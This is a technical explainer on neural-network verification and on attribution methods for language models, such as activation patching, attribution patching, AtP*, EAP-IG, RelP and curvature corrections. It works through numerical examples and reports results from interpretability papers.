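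These image properties are narrow. A typical one states that changing each pixel of a particular picture by a tiny amount won't change the label. The networks in the last row were trained to make such proofs easier, but many cases still couldn't be proved. One network classified 83.5% of a set of small images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee 66.0% of the set against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN could guarantee only 60.3%. The share of cases that exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds each rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. That increase could account for the whole drop in guarantees, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

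One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns chatbot safety, including questions about medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier receives 30 of them. For each sentence, the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every input in a box around the sentence and its paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model or new paraphrases that fall outside the box.

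A verifier's answer is also only as reliable as its software. SobolBox searches for bad inputs and cannot prove that none exist, yet the competition gave it credit for 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

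### Depth and attention

To draw the lines around a neuron, a verifier needs the range of that neuron's input. It can calculate this range exactly in the first layer. In later layers, it calculates the range from earlier neurons that it has already replaced with lines, so the range is too wide and the new lines are further from the ReLU.

Suppose a neuron deep in the network actually receives values between −1 and 1, but the calculated range is −2 to 2. Its largest gap doubles from 0.5 to 1. Another neuron may have an actual range of 0.5 to 2, so it is always on and should have no gap. If its calculated range is −0.5 to 3, it becomes uncertain and has a gap of 0.43. Both gaps then widen the ranges in the next layer. A late neuron's weighted gap can therefore be large because of looseness that started much earlier. Splitting an early neuron may shrink many later gaps at once, but a score that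 counts only a neuron's own gap does not include this benefit.

Attention layers, which transformers use to move information between words or parts of an image, are harder still to bound because they multiply values that both depend on the input. If x and y each range from −1 to 1, their product is 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). Any flat plane that stays above the product must be at least 1 at both points, so it is also at least 1 halfway between them, where the product is zero, leaving a gap of at least 1. If both ranges double, this minimum gap becomes 4, whereas a ReLU's gap would only double. Attention also uses exponentials and division to turn scores into weights, which it then multiplies by further values.

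Splitting is also less effective for products. A split ReLU becomes two exact straight lines, but a product stays curved however many times its range is divided. Halving the range of x reduces the gap from 1 to 0.5, and further splits never bring it to zero.

Designers had to simplify the competition's vision transformers considerably. These models have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and they use an easier operation in place of the standard layer normalisation. The Llama models in the previous section have 8 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many.

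### Estimating the average instead

A guarantee has to cover every input in a range, however unlikely. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) instead consider the average output over random inputs. One can estimate this average by running the network on many samples, but they calculate it from the weights without running the network.

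If the inputs x₁ and x₂ to the small network from Bunel and colleagues are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then x₁ + x₂ is normal with variance 2. The average of its ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.564, and the same holds for −x₁ − x₂. The output subtracts both ReLUs, so its average is exactly −2/√π, or about −1.128. The output has no guaranteed minimum here, because normal variables can be arbitrarily large.

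Later layers are harder because the output of a ReLU is not normal. But when a neuron adds up many such outputs with random weights, the sum is nearly normal. The method therefore tracks the cumulants of each layer's values, which are their means, their variances and covariances, and corrections for departures from a normal distribution. K is the highest order it tracks. With K = 1, it uses each neuron's mean and an average variance. K = 2 adds the covariances, and higher values add the corrections.

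The theory applies to multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) with independent random weights, normally distributed inputs and a fixed number of layers. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, though the experiments use ReLUs. Under these conditions, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough.

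At width 256, this version outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, sampling was better than the version with K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the current code is less competitive in running time.

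The result most relevant to safety is Wu and colleagues' method for estimating the probability of a rare event, in this case that a neuron's input exceeds a threshold. The method uses about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Estimating from that many samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700, but the method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower. Such an estimate can indicate how often a rule fails, but it cannot prove that the rule never fails.

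The method would be a poor match for the ACAS Xu networks. It performs badly on narrow networks, and these have only 50 neurons per layer. Their weights are also trained, and training can give weights structure that the calculation ignores. ARC hopes to record this structure as training creates it and use it to correct the estimate, but one of its researchers writes that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

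### Assigning the average's error to layers

The average-case estimate does have an error that can be divided between layers. At each layer, the method introduces a local error by leaving out higher-order terms, and later layers carry that error forward. Wu and colleagues' proof follows the errors layer by layer, but it bounds their typical size over random weights and does not calculate how much each layer contributes in a particular network.

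To calculate those contributions, one could restore the next-order terms at a single layer, measure how much the values tracked there change, and multiply that change by the final estimate's sensitivity to those values. One backward pass would give the sensitivities, because the estimate is differentiable. The next-order calculation would serve as the reference, as a finer mesh does when a differential equation is solved numerically.

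This reference is reasonable for wide random networks, where each extra order reduces the error. Wu and colleagues found that raising K could make the estimate worse in narrow, deep networks, so the difference between two orders would be a poor measure of the local error there.

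## Finding the attention heads behind a language model's answer

To trace a language model's answer to its internal components, researchers usually take reference values from the same model running on a second prompt. Rescaling a unit then leaves its contribution unchanged. The method requires only ordinary runs of the model, so it works on transformers far too large for a verifier.

The standard example is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does it. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Their quantity of interest J was the logit difference, the logit of the right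 name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a list of values for each word of the prompt, called the residual stream, which its layers read and add to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. For each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of information from them to the current word's list. Each layer also has an MLP block, a set of neurons that works on one word's list at a time. The model computes the logits from the last word's list.

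Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads involved in the task. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. Four others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers give an average of 59% of their attention to the right name and copy it to the output. Two other heads lower the logit of the right name.

### Swapping in values from a second prompt

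Activation patching measures the effect of one head in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, often called the clean prompt, and record J.
2. Run it on a second prompt, often called the corrupted prompt, and store every head's output. For the name task, this can be the same sentence with three unrelated names.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with its stored value and recompute everything that depends on it.
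4. Subtract the original J from the new one.

The procedure then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other head. One can also put clean values into the corrupted run to see which restore the answer. Wang and colleagues mostly used a variant called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits.

If x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and a_c the output of component c, the effect of patching c is

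J(x with a_c(x) replaced by a_c(x′)) − J(x)

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced while working from a project at Anthropic, estimates this effect with a gradient:

(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂J/∂a_c

This is the contribution formula again, with the difference between two prompts in place of the local error.

Exact patching needs one run per component. Qwen3-4B, the largest model in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. The models in that paper have up to 350,208 neurons, so patching every neuron could take about 350,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching scores all the neurons with two forward passes and one backward pass.

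The scores are useful for ranking components, but they don't divide the change in J among the components, because each score compares two complete runs. The name movers depend on the heads that detect repetition, so the effects of patching each group partly overlap.

### When the difference is an error

In the name task, the corrupted prompt lacks the information needed for the answer, so swapping in its activations makes the answer worse. The difference between a head's activations on the two prompts shows how the head responds to the names. It would count as an error only if the second prompt gave the activation the head should have had.

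Wang and colleagues also built sentences that GPT-2 small often gets wrong. If "Mary had a good day" comes between the two clauses, the model rates "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. If the extra sentence is about John instead, the figure is 0.4%. The John version would be a reasonable reference for tracing the error, because the right answer is still "Mary" and the model nearly always gives it. The obvious heads to test are those that steer attention away from "John". They normally attend to its second occurrence, but in the difficult sentences they also attend to the second "Mary". Replacing their outputs with those from the John version would test whether this extra attention causes the wrong answers.

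Even then, the difference would not be purely error. In one sentence Mary had a good day and in the other John did, and a head that works perfectly may need to pass that difference on. Comparing a pair of prompts cannot separate such legitimate differences from faulty ones.

### How the second prompt and the metric change the ranking

Suppose two heads each output a single number, R and P. R is 1 if a name occurs twice and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the repeated name is the second one mentioned, −1 if it is the first, and 0 if no name repeats. Let the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" be J = 3RP. For the original sentence, R and P are both 1, so J is 3.

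| Second prompt | Effect of patching R | Effect of patching P |
|---|---|---|
| Same names, but Mary gives the drink | 0 | −6 |
| Three unrelated names | −3 | −3 |

R appears irrelevant with the same names, because a name is still repeated, but it matters as much as P with unrelated names. The effects in the bottom row add up to −6, although replacing both values lowers J by only 3.

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over many sentences. They used sentences with unrelated names because an average over ordinary name-task sentences would still contain the information that some name occurs twice.

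*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared five ways of corrupting the instructions to two models that control robots. Substituting synonyms or the names of absent objects had fairly small effects, while removing the instruction's text or reversing directions (such as "left" for "right") had large ones. Someone who tried only synonyms might have concluded that neither model used the instruction much.

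The choice of J matters too. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 50%, "John" 2.5% and all other words together 47.5%. Patching head A lowers the logits of both names by 1.39, perhaps because A signals that a name should come next. Patching head B raises the logit of "John" by 1.39 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Head patched | Change in logit difference | Change in log-probability of "Mary" |
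|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.89 |
| B | −1.39 | −0.07 |

The two metrics rank the heads in opposite orders. The logit difference is better for finding how the model chooses between the names, but it cannot detect a head that supports both. Accuracy might not change for either head, since "Mary" could remain the most likely word in both cases.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the logit difference because most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, but also recommend plotting several metrics. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus in the literature on such choices.

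### How well the rankings recover a mechanism

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing how well these methods find a circuit, the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. It keeps the connections that a method ranks highest, replaces the values passing along all the others with values from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The distance score is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect match, so zero is best.

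They also trained a model to do the name task with a circuit they had specified. For this model, the score is the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5. The other columns show the distance score on the name task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
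|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same, with the gradient averaged between the prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

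Attribution patching of connections did far better than chance, and on GPT-2 small it nearly matched exact patching. Ranking whole components instead of connections did worse, at least partly because including a component means including all its outgoing connections, so the circuits cannot be as small. Averaging the gradient is one of several ways to correct the linear estimate that attribution patching uses.

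Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples because it was so slow, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Exact patching's score of 0.28 on the known circuit is harder to explain, because too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not far below it.

The reference values also affected the results. When the ranking used average activations instead of those from a second prompt, the distance score on GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. But this comparison favours the second prompt because the benchmark's evaluation uses the same kind of replacement.

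The scores were worse on harder tasks. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, attribution patching on Llama scored 0.18, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, the most effective improvements included combining several rankings and filtering out components with unstable effects.

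A good distance score shows that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but other circuits might do so as well. Comparison with the known circuit is a more direct test, but it covers only one specially trained model, on which the best score was 0.81. The benchmark is meant for tasks that a model can do well, so its results may not carry over to wrong answers, which could involve less regular mechanisms.

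### Are the circuits consistent and specific?

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, mostly the same components should matter from one example to the next. Removing the circuit should also damage that task more than removing another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were the name task, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

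For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used attribution patching with an averaged gradient to find the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They did all this separately for heads and MLP blocks, and for individual neurons.

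| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's list that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. For example, removing the addition circuit typically damaged performance on the science questions about as much as removing the science circuit. One reason is that the circuits consist largely of MLP blocks that are necessary for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A component may therefore rank high only because the model relies on it for nearly everything.

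The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons mattered consistently across examples. An average over many examples could therefore be a poor guide to why the model gave a particular answer, which is often what someone tracing an error wants to know.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with relevance patching, which uses different rules for the backward pass. The contrast between components and neurons remained, but the circuits changed a great deal. For heads and blocks, changing the method affected the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits for two different tasks, both found with averaged gradients, had an overlap of 0.56.

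Larger models also seem to have task-specific neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their values with those from a second prompt. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for tasks in other domains. This suggests that the neurons are specific to broad domains, but it does not show that the same neurons matter for every example.

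A model can use several mechanisms for a single task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B for addition problems with one to eight digits in each number. The rankings formed roughly five groups, depending on the lengths of the numbers. Problems with the longer number first fell into different groups from those with the longer number second, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. Reference values from a second prompt could therefore come from a different mechanism if its numbers have different lengths.

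### Self-repair and backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the right name. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers.

This is an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that removing one attention layer could make another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

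Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct word's logit without going through later components. They compared this with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair on average. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

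They found two causes:

- **Normalisation.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so dividing by the smaller number amplifies everything else. Suppose the right word's logit is 15 and the head adds 0.5 of it. If removing the head raises the scale of what remains by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this, but treat the figure as rough.
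- **Less suppression.** Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two heads that normally lower the logit of the right name.

Self-repair makes the statement "this head matters" ambiguous. The name movers matter in that they produce most of the answer, but the model can give nearly the same answer without them. A large patching effect is good evidence that the output depends on a component, at least for the chosen pair of prompts, but a small effect is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a backup may have taken over.

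The same problem arises when tracing an error. If two heads promote the wrong name and either one is enough to cause the error, correcting only one changes little, so patching them one at a time could wrongly suggest that neither is responsible. The effect appears only when both are corrected together, and single-component scores don't measure that interaction.

A circuit can match the model's behaviour and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They then searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some groups left the circuit's logit difference as much as 3.09 away from the model's, which was 3.56 before any heads were removed.

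Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging to circuit research than it might seem. A circuit search only needs to identify which components are important, and a few components have much larger effects than the rest, so those few should still stand out after partial repair. This argument is reasonable for text in general, where repair is incomplete. It is weaker for narrow tasks, as the 5% drop shows, and they acknowledge that repair can be complete there.

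### Screening with gradients and confirming with runs

Defenders of attribution patching treat its scores as provisional. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note that exact patching of every component can take prohibitive amounts of compute in the largest models. They propose using gradients to screen the components, then exactly patching the most promising ones. For a model with 350,208 neurons, testing the top 0.1% individually would take about 350 runs, a thousandth of the number needed to test every neuron.

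Han and colleagues' experiment followed this pattern, although they tested the selected neurons as a group. Wulff and Cangelosi also ran exact patching on the layers that attribution patching selected. The estimates closely matched the exact effects in one of their robot models, GR00T N1.7, but not in the other, π0.5, so a close match in one model doesn't justify skipping the check on another.

An exact test removes false positives, since a component with a high score but no real effect will fail it. Testing components in groups can also reveal some backup components that individual tests miss. But an exact test normally uses the same second prompt and the same J as the screening, so it can confirm that swapping in a value changes the answer, but not that the value was the right one to use.

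A short list also omits components that the gradient wrongly scores near zero, so they never reach the exact test. Kramár and colleagues found two ways attribution patching produces these false negatives. They proposed changes to reduce both, and a method for bounding the probability that any false negatives remain.

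## Measuring and correcting the error of attribution patching

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope at the clean prompt poorly predicts the full effect of a patch. Running the exact patch shows the error for one component, but a large model has too many components to patch each one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers have therefore tried to correct the estimate and, more recently, to estimate its error.

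### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each word a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two words, the first word's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its score minus the other word's. If d is 6, the weight is 0.9975 and barely changes with small changes in d, because the slope there is only 0.0025. If the second prompt gives d = −6, the exact patch lowers the weight to 0.0025, a fall of 0.995. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change in d, −12, and predicts a fall of 0.03.

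Each attention score comes from multiplying a query, computed from the current word, by a key, computed from a word it could attend to. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, AtP* removed most of the false negatives among the attention components.

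### Effects that cancel

A component can affect J both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the effect through one later layer is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 10% too large in magnitude, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value, even though neither part is off by more than 10%.

To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −0.99 leaves an estimate of 1.0, which in a 24-layer model raises the component's score from 0.01 to 0.05. Reusing intermediate results cuts the number of backward passes by about half. Because the score averages absolute values, it can rank components but no longer estimates the change in J.

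Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that this repair helped most in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, so these two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

### Averaging the gradient between the prompts

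*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced another repair, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the attention example, averaging the slope at d = 4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8 gives a predicted fall of 1.005, close to the true 0.995.

With m points, EAP-IG takes m forward and backward passes regardless of the number of components, because it moves all the components at once. As a result, each component's score includes part of its interactions with the others. In the opening section's example, J = s² with s = 3a + 0.1b, and the reference values raise a by 0.1 and b by 1. Moving both together gives scores of 0.36 for a and 0.12 for b, which add up to the true joint change of 0.48. Patching a alone changes J by 0.33, and patching b alone changes it by 0.09. The remaining 0.06 comes from the interaction between a and b, which EAP-IG divides equally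 between their scores.

Moving one component at a time would avoid this and, with enough points, give the exact effect of each patch. But at ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, far more computation than patching every head exactly.

On many tasks, EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found by ordinary attribution patching. Exact patching sometimes found better circuits than either method.

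### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but changes the backward pass to use rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. These rules treat certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scale that normalisation divides by.

GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, illustrates such a rule. It computes x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Near x = −0.75 its slope is almost zero, so attribution patching predicts almost no effect from any patch. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant and uses its value there, 0.227, in place of the slope. If the patch moves x to 0, RelP predicts a rise of 0.170, which is exactly right. If the patch moves x to 1, it predicts 0.40, but the true rise is 1.01.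 RelP is closer than attribution patching in both cases, but it is accurate only for patches that end near zero.

Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-task prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Correlation does not measure the size of the error, since it would be just as high if every estimate were half the true effect. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. One reason may be that treating attention weights as constant leaves out any effect a head has by changing where a later head attends, and four of the heads in the name task work this way. Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing the rules for attention more carefully.

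EAP-IG and RelP also disagree with each other. Li and Subramani found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same example. If both rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from exact patching, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. So on a typical example, at least one of the two had a correlation below 0.9 with exact patching.

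### Estimating the missing curvature

None of these methods estimates how wrong its own scores are. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the largest part of the error and add it back. Let δ be the change a patch makes to one component's output, and let H be the Hessian of J (its second derivatives) with respect to that output. Then

true change − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

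The first term is the curvature in the direction of the patch. The second, Φ(δ), is the cubic remainder, which is at most L₃|δ|³/6, where L₃ is a smoothness constant that limits how quickly H changes along the patch. For small patches, the curvature term is much larger than the remainder.

H is too large to write out if δ covers many values, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ, a Hessian-vector product. Two backward passes supply it:

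1. The first pass computes the gradient of J, and the program keeps a record of the arithmetic it used.
2. The program multiplies the gradient by δ and adds up the results. This gives a single number, the slope of J in the direction of the patch.
3. The second pass differentiates that number, which gives Hδ. Multiplying by δ again gives δᵀHδ.

In the example J = s², the gradient is (6s, 0.2s). With δ = (0.1, 1), the slope in the direction of the patch is 0.6s + 0.2s = 0.8s. Differentiating 0.8s with respect to a and b gives Hδ = (2.4, 0.08), so δᵀHδ = 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32. Half of this, 0.16, is exactly the amount the first-order estimate missed.

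Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is trustworthy, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

| Patch | First-order estimate | Curvature term | Reliability score | Corrected estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
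| b only | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| a and b as one component | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The corrected estimates are exact because the second derivative of s² is constant, so the cubic remainder is zero. With a threshold of 0.3, one of the values Zhang and Wang use, the score flags a but not b. If a and b both start at zero, the first-order estimate is zero and the score has no finite value. Zhang and Wang's procedure always flags this case, and here the curvature term recovers the whole change of 0.64.

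### Large patches

The correction works much less well for saturated attention. At d = 6, the curvature term increases the predicted fall from 0.03 to 0.21, still far short of the actual fall of 0.995. The reliability score is about 6, which flags the estimate as unreliable.

To reduce this error, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and calculate a slope and a curvature term at the start of each. With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.991. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², while the computation required grows in proportion to K.

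Neither the correction nor the score works reliably for a ReLU. If a patch moves the ReLU's input from 2 to −2, its output falls by 2, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of 4. The curvature at that point is zero, so the score is also zero and does not reflect the error. The theory requires smooth functions, which the language models in Zhang and Wang's tests use.

### Screening, flagging and fixing

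Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged components' estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components tested. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off.

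One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect in the name task, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged it, and adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The curvature term was still a poor estimate of the error, at 0.230 compared with a true error of 0.591 (an effectivity index of 0.39).

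The case that this procedure saves compute is less convincing. The score and the correction need the same Hessian-vector product, so anyone who has computed the score already has the correction. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components on GPT-2 gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute, but the 28% appears to leave out the compute needed for the scores. Flagging makes more sense if the next step takes more compute, as the multi-step correction does.

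Correcting the estimate for one component by itself takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. The correction can therefore save time only if one Hessian-vector product serves many components. An appendix to the paper describes computing a single product for all the components and reading each one's correction from the entries that correspond to it.

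Those entries also include the component's interactions with all the others, which the paper's theory for isolated patches leaves out. In the example, this batched version adds 0.12 for a and 0.04 for b, instead of 0.09 and 0.01. The corrected estimates become 0.36 and 0.12, matching EAP-IG. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B on the name task. The square root of the summed squares of a head's interactions with the other 1,151 heads was typically 77 times the head's own curvature term. The interactions may partly cancel, but they could still make up most of a correction that includes them.

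One way around this is to randomly reverse the sign of each component's patch before computing the product. The interaction terms then vary in sign across trials and average out. In the example, a's correction is 0.12 when the two signs agree and 0.06 when they differ, and these average to the correct 0.09. But with interactions 77 times as large as the wanted term, averaging them out would take a great many trials.

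### How much error the correction removes

Zhang and Wang mainly measure the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their tests included the name task and completing factual statements, where the second prompt has one word replaced at random. The last column of the table shows results when the gradient is averaged over ten points, moving one head at a time.

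| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

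The five-step correction removed 82% of the error on Llama's name task but only 8% on its factual task. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction more than doubled the error.

The paper calls the averaged gradient infeasible on Llama because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. By the paper's count, however, the five-step correction and the ten-point average both need ten backward passes per head. The five-step correction takes less compute only if it handles many heads at once, and its result then includes interactions between those heads.

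Another result suggests that curvature does not explain all of the error. Averaging a single head's gradient over enough points should reproduce the exact effect, and Zhang and Wang treat its accuracy as the best achievable. Yet on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. The multi-step correction also improved little beyond ten steps. Something else must make the estimated effects differ from the measured ones on this task, but the paper does not identify it. The same may be true of the factual tasks, where both methods level off at about 41% on Gemma.

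The correction improves some rankings. On a task about which years come after a given year, attribution patching found 70.1% of GPT-2 small's five most important heads, and the five-step correction found 83.2%. Across all heads, the one-step correction barely changed the rankings.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the missing curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the patched component's own non-linear function. For a neuron with input z and function f, they compared the second derivatives of J and f with respect to z. The derivative of J was 2 to 66 times as large as that of f, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

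This comparison is unfair to the local correction. If h = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²J/dz² = f″(z) · dJ/dh + f′(z)² · d²J/dh²

The first term comes from the neuron's own curvature and the second from the rest of the network. The local correction in the test was ½f″(z)δ², which leaves out dJ/dh, the sensitivity of J to the neuron's output. This factor varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the test correction would have done badly even if all the curvature had been local.

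The paper's other results suggest that, for neurons, the error comes mainly from local curvature. The exact effect of patching a neuron is the same before and after its non-linear function, but on Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. The two estimates differ only by the neuron's own function, so that function seems to cause most of the error. Applying the Hessian correction before the function still left an error of 11.7%, so patching after the function was more accurate. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to patch after the function for this reason.

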